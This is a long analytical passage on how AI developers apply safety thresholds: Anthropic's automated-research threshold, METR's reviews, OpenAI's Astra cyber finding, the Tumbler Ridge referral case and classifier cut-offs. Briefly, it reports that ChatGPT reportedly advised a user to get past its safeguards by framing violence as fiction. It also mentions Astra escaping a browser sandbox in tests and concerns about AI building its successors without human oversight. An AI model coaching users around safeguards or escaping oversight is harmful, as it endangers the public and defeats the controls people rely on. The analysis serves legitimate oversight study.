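| After the July breach | No announced finding | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | Its largest planned training run and many smaller workloads were still on hold |
| 28 August | No new finding | Restarted the large run |
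| 1 September | Critical | Some small experimental runs were still on hold |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing development. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, not just training and tests. It estimated that this added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. OpenAI did not stop development altogether, and Axios noted that Anthropic had not either, though it was also limiting some releases.

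By 1 September, OpenAI had better evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

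One part of the definition requires "many" critical systems, and a sceptic could still object that one browser and one operating system are not many. OpenAI judged that the evidence as a whole was enough. If it had waited for this evidence before adding the extra controls, it would have worked on Astra without them for more than three weeks, when the model probably already had the abilities in question.

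### A less strict reading for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic applied the burden of proof somewhat differently to Opus 4.6. It called its case for ruling out automated research "more tenuous than for any previous model" and wrote that it was difficult to rule this out cleanly. Its policy required it to treat doubtful cases as having crossed the threshold, but it still determined that the model had not. This made little practical difference because the model already had the required security and Anthropic prepared the report on sabotage risks that a positive finding would also have required.

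Anthropic was also substantially uncertain about the higher weapons threshold, but it did not act as though the model had crossed it. It expected models above that threshold to need ASL-4 safeguards, which the policy had not yet specified. The experts' many errors in the virus trial were a good reason to think that the model fell short of the threshold. Even so, Anthropic seems to have been most willing to take precautions it already had ready, which fits Karnofsky's account of how burdensome consequences put pressure on findings. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a later model.

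### The Challenger launch

The best-known case of a reversed burden of proof is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that the rubber O-rings in the joints would not seal properly in the cold. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they advised against launching below 53°F but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. Challenger took off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

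A contractor normally had to show that its rocket was ready to fly. The night before the Challenger launch, NASA officials instead objected that Thiokol's engineers could not prove the O-rings would fail. Brian Russell, then a programme manager at Thiokol, told Michigan Public (2026) that such proof was impossible: "Essentially, you have to show that it's going to fail."

To write *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records. She traced the decision to launch back to earlier flights, on which the O-rings had suffered damage without causing a disaster. Engineers and managers had gradually come to accept this damage as normal, which she called the "normalization of deviance". They did not have to break rules to do this. According to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan found she had to call the managers' supposed violations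 "alleged".

AI companies could drift in a similar way. They stop using tests that have become too easy for their models, and each new model looks only slightly more capable than the last one, which caused no catastrophe. Anthropic warns of a "frog-boiling effect" with one of its biology tests, in which gradual changes hide the fact that an important threshold has been crossed.

Information can also be lost before it reaches the people making a decision. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers still opposed it. Similarly, an executive who read only "0 of 16" would not have known that five people had first given a different answer, although Anthropic published those answers in its system card.

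In other respects the comparison is unfair to Anthropic. Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay and their managers overruled them, but there is no sign that Anthropic's testers opposed the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic also published its doubts, and METR reached the same conclusion about the risk from other evidence. With Opus 4 and Astra, both companies put the burden of proof on showing safety, as NASA should have done. Thiokol's engineers also had physical evidence of damage from earlier flights and a specific temperature below which they did not want to launch, while AI testers still disagree about what to measure.

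## A worked case: Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic first wrote a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in October 2024 and has revised the wording four times since. On 10 November 2026, it disclosed that it had met the latest version, although it had not found that any existing model crossed it. The wording allows the threshold to be met without such a finding, but leaves unclear how much Anthropic must then do.

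The threshold concerns AI that could replace big teams of leading researchers, or "dramatically accelerate" what they do, in fields where rapid advances might endanger international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now it assesses only AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to measure. Faster AI research could also quickly bring about every other danger the policy covers.

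### Two ways to meet the threshold

In March 2025 Anthropic split its original threshold into two levels. The lower level was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic later applied it to Claude Opus 4.6. The higher level was the ability to make AI progress dramatically faster. Version 3.4 of the framework has a single threshold, which Anthropic can meet either by substituting AI for researchers or by using AI to speed up progress.

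Substitution means that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Acceleration has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at double the baseline rate.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
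- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

The baseline is the faster of two rates. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.

These conditions require different amounts of evidence. The role of automation only has to be "plausible", so an honest disagreement about causes would not normally prevent a finding. The word "expect" is looser still, because the policy sets no deadline for the expected doubling.

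### What counts as doubled progress

Anthropic uses "doubled progress" to mean achieving in one year what would take two years at the baseline rate. In its example, a developer uses 3 times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A second year multiplies this by 9 again, so doubled progress is an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. More generally, progress at *k* times the baseline rate gives a yearly gain of 9ᵏ.

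If AI improves only the algorithms, algorithmic progress has to more than double. If computing power still grows 3-fold in a year, the algorithms must become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in that year. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, that is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

Researchers would have to speed up even more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Without extra computing power, progress *s* times as fast takes *s*² times as much labour. Cotra puts *s* between 2 and 3, which means 4 to 9 times as much labour, and raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

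Cotra calls this very uncertain, but it helps explain Anthropic's warning that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. On the same assumptions, doubling their productivity would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast and, in Anthropic's example, overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

### The revisions of April and July 2026

Anthropic changed this threshold twice within five months of launching version 3 of its policy. It called the April revision "mostly clarificatory" but said it also included "some substantive changes" to make the threshold better reflect what the company had intended. The changelog does not list those changes, so readers have to compare the two versions to find them.

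In May, METR (2026) criticised the February Risk Report for overlooking that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. The acceleration route covers that case, so it is a better early warning than substitution alone.

In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress much faster than it otherwise would be, but other factors had slowed it so much that the overall pace was no higher than before. Its reason was that the slowdown might continue to offset AI's contribution, so the overall pace might never increase.

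The hypothetical cases below show how the two baselines work. The fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly is 1.

| Case | Pace without AI | Actual pace | Compared with no AI | Compared with the earlier record | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds to steady progress | 1 | 2 | 2 times | 2 times | Yes |
| AI only offsets a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | 2 times | 1 time | No |
| AI more than offsets a slowdown | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times | No |
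| More computing power does part of the work | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 times | 2 times | No |

The third case is the most questionable. AI has doubled the pace of research and progress is faster than ever, but Anthropic would not have met the threshold.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound if the threshold is meant only to detect what it calls "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. But a company that owes half its progress to its models depends on them heavily, even if its total progress hasn't risen. Some of the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold, such as logging and checking AI's work, would be useful well before it is reached. The policy suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible, but it doesn't include any.

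The revision took effect on 8 July, and the next Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Although this timing also looks suspicious, the change probably did not decide the result. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic did not yet believe that AI was making its research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, so it would not have met the threshold even without the comparison with past progress.

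### "Less than a factor of 2"

In the Risk Report it published on 14 August, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company seemed less confident in that rating, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production software. The company had also disclosed Model 2, a model it did not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

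In the public version, Anthropic estimated that its leading indicators implied an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly sure that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had since become a key factor in maintaining that pace.

The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR later calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

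With a baseline gain of 9-fold a year, a factor of 1.97 raises the gain to 76-fold and a factor of 2 raises it to 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. Anthropic's public wording was literally true and matched its best guess, but a reader could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and that wording probably wouldn't have revealed a commercial secret.

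The burden of proof also mattered. Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to rule out having crossed the threshold, and an estimate of 1.97, with an admission that the true figure might exceed 2, would hardly have done that. Under version 3.4, the threshold depends on the company's own determination, so the same doubt favours a finding that Anthropic has not reached it.

It is also unclear how Anthropic applied the word "expect" in August. A company that estimates 1.97 and sees its models' contribution growing might well expect to reach 2 soon. Anthropic could reply that it thought the estimate was too high and that the trend might level off. But less than three months later, it based its determination on that kind of expectation.

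### METR's two documents

METR assessed the August finding in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the Risk Report. METR's researchers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who had worked on the question leaned towards thinking it had not. METR therefore disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how the company had described a close judgment.

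On the same day, METR released a broader study of how fast Anthropic was progressing in October, based on eleven weeks of unusually wide access to internal data and staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

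Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives several estimates based on this index. The last column below applies them to a hypothetical baseline gain of 9-fold a year.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) | 81-fold (17 to 729) |
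| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 65-fold (27 to 470) |
| Index, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| Index, including models from all developers | 1.4 | 22-fold |

The 95 per cent interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about task difficulty. METR found that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure it got when it included other developers. Earlier analysis may have underrated Anthropic's older models, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

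METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. An 80 per cent share would easily satisfy the policy's condition that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

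Sam McCandlish wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa describes McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he appears to have returned to the role since Jared Kaplan took it over in 2024.

### Had Anthropic already crossed it?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study and saw only the public version of the report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Staff had said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, close to the speedup Cotra estimated a doubling would require. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

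Cotra may well be right, but METR measured something slightly different from what the policy requires. Its baseline was Anthropic's average pace over about a year and a half, including a relatively slow stretch, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI. METR also limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns "aggregate capabilities". AP (2026) left out that limit when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, and METR's findings made that expectation quite reasonable.

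In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that anyone found the results surprising. Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and at about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. The estimate rose to about 1.9 once METR included more of Anthropic's unreleased models. Without those models, Mowshowitz notes, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Outsiders who saw only public releases would therefore have had good reason to doubt an acceleration that Anthropic's staff could already see.

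### The filings and the system card

Anthropic disclosed its determination in a filing for its stock market listing. Zinner's comparison of the documents shows that the company's position had changed considerably over the preceding two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
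| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider that this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

In the first amendment, Anthropic also stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It dropped that statement in the second amendment and based its determination on its general pace of improvement and on "what we expect from future models", not on the performance of existing ones. It was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications".

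The system card and the final filing are compatible, though they appear to contradict each other. In the card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing its researchers, which is a matter of substitution. The filing concerned acceleration, which can only be true of a series of models. Even so, someone who read only the card would have misunderstood the company's position a day later, although Anthropic did promise in the card to publish more on acceleration soon.

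There is good reason to act on an expectation because much of the evidence, as Anthropic noted in the filing, comes from "lagging indicators". By the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for proof would always respond late. Anthropic had admitted that it noticed one acceleration only afterwards, and it deserves credit for admitting this and for not waiting again.

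However, an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. According to Zinner, the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publicly discussing evidence that included forecasts for future models. Mowshowitz read the original October filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan. A company with that plan presumably expects to double its pace at some point, so the main question was how soon, and the policy does not set a time limit.

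Anthropic was also under less of the pressure against a positive finding that Karnofsky had described, because this finding did not force a pause and investors could read it as a sign of technical strength. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the first amendment, made this point but also noted that new safety limits might slow the company's commercial plans. These incentives do not show that Anthropic exaggerated, and METR's evidence suggests that it did not. They do support Karnofsky's view that companies more readily report crossing a threshold when doing so harms them less.

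### What the determination triggers

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Its plan for that point includes ambitious research on protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers, and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to look for threats from people or models. The plan also calls for systematic alignment assessments and internal testers who can find more ways around Anthropic's safeguards than everyone in its bug bounty programmes combined.

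Other duties in the policy have their own conditions, and not all of them cover a finding about future models.

| Duty | When it applies | Does a finding about future models activate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the company's plan for this threshold | Anthropic meets the threshold | Yes, on a natural reading |
| Get outside review of a Risk Report | The report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions | Probably not, on the literal wording |
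| Publish an analysis within 30 days | Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed | No |
| Make a strong argument for safety, and delay if necessary | Anthropic has or "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Perhaps in part, but the evidence about competitors would be hard to get |
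| Match competitors' safety measures, and delay if necessary | Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments | Not until Anthropic has such a model |

The most important uncertainty is whether a model that Anthropic only expects to build can trigger the duty of outside review. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that "it" crosses the threshold, and a Risk Report covers models already in use. Under a literal reading, a model that Anthropic only expects to build therefore cannot trigger a review. The duty in the table's fourth row supports this reading, because it expressly includes models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and the rule on outside review does not use those words.

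The policy's purpose supports the opposite reading. Anthropic writes that the threshold is "intended to reflect" its definition of highly capable models, which suggests that the two should go together. Its plan for the threshold also lists Risk Reports "subject to external review", with no condition about redactions, although a footnote describes the list as a summary of commitments made elsewhere. Anthropic can hardly have intended the literal reading, under which it could meet the threshold by acceleration and never owe a review, because a pace of progress is not a model.

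The literal reading fits the rule's words better, but the broader reading makes more sense of the policy as a whole. The Responsible Scaling Officer chooses between them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could make the choice unnecessary by requesting a review, which it can do whatever the state of the models. Anthropic could also volunteer for one, as it did when it let METR review the August report.

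The policy is also unclear about how Anthropic should make such a determination. The steps for drafting, criticising and approving a Risk Report did not strictly apply, because Anthropic made this determination between two reports.

### What Anthropic did next

Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had already told investors, in the first amendment, that it had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. It was considering changing the policy to preserve human control. Such a change would address the danger behind the threshold more directly than most of the existing plan does.

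Anthropic announced its pause in general releases on 30 November. Eadicicco reported that the pause was meant to give safeguards time to keep up. This reason is close to the threshold's subject, but it doesn't show that meeting the threshold led to the pause. Amodei instead presented Anthropic's measures as "first steps towards voluntarily following" a framework proposed for legislation, which includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei considered a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued that the industry had to slow down enough to proceed safely.

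The policy did not require the pause, since it obliges Anthropic to delay only in the scenarios about competitors. A pause in general releases also has little effect on automated research, because Anthropic's staff can keep using unreleased models to build the next ones. The pause could even make the acceleration harder for outsiders to see. The delay in training the next model is more relevant, because that model might speed up research further.

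Critics want more than voluntary restraint. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get it, but he also endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence. The policy itself contains a more modest test, since every Risk Report must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. The next report is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic should then have to explain what it expected in November, and whether it thinks the finding entitles anyone outside the company to check.

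## Case-by-case decisions about users and customers

Companies make decisions about users far more often than they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Most of these decisions fall under a usage policy rather than a safety framework, but the framework depends on them because safeguards against misuse work only if the company notices misuse and acts on it.

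This is also the part of an AI company's work that most resembles Lipsky's frontline offices, because a decision can close a particular person's account or lead the police to visit them.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

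OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI concluded that she had broken the policy but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

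The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that Van Rootselaar had described gun violence over several days. It says about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the posts and did not all agree. Some thought the posts warned of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the company decided not to.

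OpenAI has worded its standard in several ways. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes a version that required "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The most important word was probably "imminent". If it means within hours or days, a shooting eight months later was not imminent in June 2025, and OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly. But if it means that someone could act at any time, the employees who wanted to call the police had a good argument.

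The most disputed question is who made the final decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed in September by people present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them with Sam Altman's approval. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but may not have direct evidence.

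Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that public relations played any part. He did not say in the statement who made the decision. British Columbia alleges more broadly in its own lawsuit that the company's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. That allegation could be true even if Kwon is right about Lehane.

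The public also has little evidence of how OpenAI recorded its reasoning. O'Leary's letter gives the conclusion but not the arguments on each side. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). On 3 December, over OpenAI's objections, a California judge ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). The logs should help outsiders judge what the reviewers could have known, but they are unlikely to show who argued for what or who made the final decision. A trial might show this, but OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass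 shooting lawsuits*).

The ban also failed, because Van Rootselaar opened another account that OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed. The company found the second account only after her name became public.

### How the standard changed

OpenAI had begun to revise its referral criteria some months before O'Leary's letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the revised criteria, a case can qualify even if the user has not mentioned a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

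However, the wording of the standard is much the same as before. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still says the company notifies the police when there is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI has mainly changed what it accepts as evidence of such a risk, and that was enough to reverse the result in this case. Someone who compared only the wording could easily have missed the change.

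A fair test of reviewers' judgment would give them a set of old cases without telling them what happened next, because it is easy to say one would refer an account to the police after its owner has killed eight people. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for something similar in March, when he wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The request was reasonable, and OpenAI would have done well to recheck old cases as soon as it loosened its referral criteria. If it loosened them before February, a recheck might have brought this account to the police's attention in time.

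But there are good reasons not to report everyone. People write about violence in fiction, ask about the news and vent their anger, and a police visit can seriously harm someone who poses no threat. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, another summary of the Journal's reporting, says OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year. Some staff wanted to refer more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) introduces an article by the law professor Michael Geist, who would rather have AI companies disclose more about how they handle such cases than report more of their users.

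Disclosure might have exposed a very strict reading of "imminent" before the shooting, though it would not have warned anyone about Van Rootselaar. OpenAI makes so few referrals a year that it could publish the number and some anonymised examples with little effort.

### How a cut-off decides

Human reviewers see only a small part of what users do. A classifier first reads each request or conversation and estimates how likely it is to be misuse. Depending on how that score compares with a cut-off, the company's system can answer the request, refuse it, send it to a weaker model or pass it to a person. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each looking for one kind of harm, and builds them from its Claude models, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

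Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 legitimate requests about biology in a day and 100 malicious ones. Its classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and the company blocks every request that scores above a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Malicious requests blocked | Malicious requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 70 | 85 | 15 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 95 | 5 | 50,000 |

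Even at the highest cut-off, about 94 per cent of the blocked requests are legitimate, because malicious requests are so rare. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 stops 25 more malicious requests and blocks 9,000 more legitimate ones, or 360 for each malicious request. Lowering it again to 50 stops only 10 more malicious requests and blocks another 40,000 legitimate ones, or 4,000 for each. An employee who chooses 70 has in effect decided that missing one malicious request is worse than blocking 360 legitimate ones but not as bad as blocking 4,000.

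Setting the cut-offs for automated systems is the system-level discretion that Bovens and Zouridis described. About a dozen people debated Van Rootselaar's account, but a small change to a cut-off can affect thousands of users without anyone discussing any of them individually. In the letter, O'Leary promises that OpenAI will periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect violence. That promise may matter as much as the new criteria for reviewers.

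The cut-off also determines the reviewers' workload. If the company in the example can check 2,000 blocked requests a day, it can check all 1,060 at a cut-off of 90 but only about a fifth of the 10,085 at a cut-off of 70. Hiring more reviewers would help, but more people would then read private conversations. A proposed class action accuses OpenAI of letting "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

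### Sending requests to a weaker model

A company can soften the choice by using two cut-offs. In the example, it could refuse requests that score above 90 and send those between 70 and 90 to a weaker model. The 9,000 legitimate users in the middle would get a worse answer instead of none, and the 25 malicious ones would get less dangerous help.

OpenAI has used this approach for cybersecurity in Codex, its coding tool. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI sends suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. After repeated flags, it can send all of a user's requests there until the user gets verified or the restriction ends. Vaughan also collects dozens of reports from developers whose ordinary work set off the filter.

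Users can object to a weaker answer only if they know they got one. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the 319-page system card that the model would silently hand some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. AI researchers protested. Within about a day, Anthropic promised to make the switch visible and to give developers who use its programming interface a reason for each refusal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction, partly on national security grounds.

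OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-5.3-Codex. Users were discovering that their requests had gone to another model while OpenAI was still planning to add notices, according to the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*.

Anthropic was right to change course. When the switch is hidden, an honest researcher may waste days on a poor answer or draw a false conclusion about what the model can do. Hiding it does make it harder for an attacker to find out which wording gets through, but an attacker can often tell from a poor answer that the switch has happened.

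### Cases the filter has not seen

Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that automated systems often get unfamiliar cases wrong with high confidence. For example, YouTube's software stopped some videos by transgender people from earning advertising money because it treated them as sexually explicit. When the creators removed the word "transgender" and changed nothing else, the videos could earn money again. The same software let through videos of cartoon characters torturing and killing each other because they looked like children's programmes.

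AI companies' filters could mistake a vaccine researcher with an unusual project for an attacker, or an attacker for a novelist. The Canadian Press describes a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical.

Alkhatib and Bernstein doubt that more training data would solve the problem, because the hardest cases are rare and the world keeps changing. Classifiers built from language models should do better than YouTube's did, but a company still learns of a confident mistake only if someone complains or checks.

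They therefore recommend improving appeals by having someone with no stake in the original decision hear them, and by showing users the earlier cases that the software considered similar, so that users can explain why theirs is different. Independent appeals would suit AI companies well. Showing users similar cases would be risky for a filter on biological weapons, since examples of allowed and blocked requests would help an attacker find the boundary between them. The company could show those examples to an independent reviewer instead.

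### Exemptions for vetted users

A company can relax the cut-off for people it trusts instead of raising it for everyone. If vetted scientists sent 4,000 of the 10,000 legitimate requests blocked at a cut-off of 70, exempting them would leave 6,000 wrongly blocked, without letting through any more malicious requests from the general public. But an attacker might pass the vetting or steal a vetted account.

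OpenAI makes case-by-case decisions about users who do security work. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* warns that the filters may affect legitimate security professionals. OpenAI offers them a verification process, and it provides more capable or permissive models by invitation only. For GPT-5.5, it promised approved users fewer refusals when they analysed malware, looked for vulnerabilities or tested patches, but it continued to block activities such as stealing credentials.

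OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* explains that once OpenAI has approved an organisation, the organisation's own administrators switch on access for particular projects or people. An administrator at a security firm therefore helps decide who can use a model with weaker safeguards. This is sensible, because the administrator knows the staff much better than OpenAI does. But it means that OpenAI relies on the judgment of people it does not employ and may know little about.

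Access decisions are less transparent in biology. Anthropic includes "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" among the protections it promises to maintain for models that could help make known weapons. The promise includes no criteria for who counts as trusted and no appeal for anyone Anthropic turns down. Publishing every detail would help impostors, but Anthropic could at least tell applicants what evidence they need and who will assess it.

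### Government customers

With government customers, a company has to judge how they will use the model rather than who they are. OpenAI expects to work with the United States and its allies on national security, but an alliance is not enough. It also considers democratic governance, human rights and oversight, and may consider strategic interests. A company could use such broad considerations to justify either accepting or rejecting many of the same customers.

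Governments can also put far more pressure on a company than other customers can. Anthropic refused to give the US Department of War full access to its models because it objected to language that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the department then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which restricted the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. In June 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, rejected the company's request to withdraw the label. Exemptions for governments are therefore partly negotiated, and a company that keeps to its own rules may lose a lot of business.

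### What happens when users appeal

Anthropic has published figures on bans and appeals. The figures for late 2024 come from Anthropic (2025), and the rest come from two later updates, one of which, also cited as Anthropic (2025), covers the first half of 2025. The last column shows successful appeals divided by all appeals in the same period. It is approximate because some appeals may concern earlier bans.

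| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

Online platforms in the European Union have reversed far more of their decisions. According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million content decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them.

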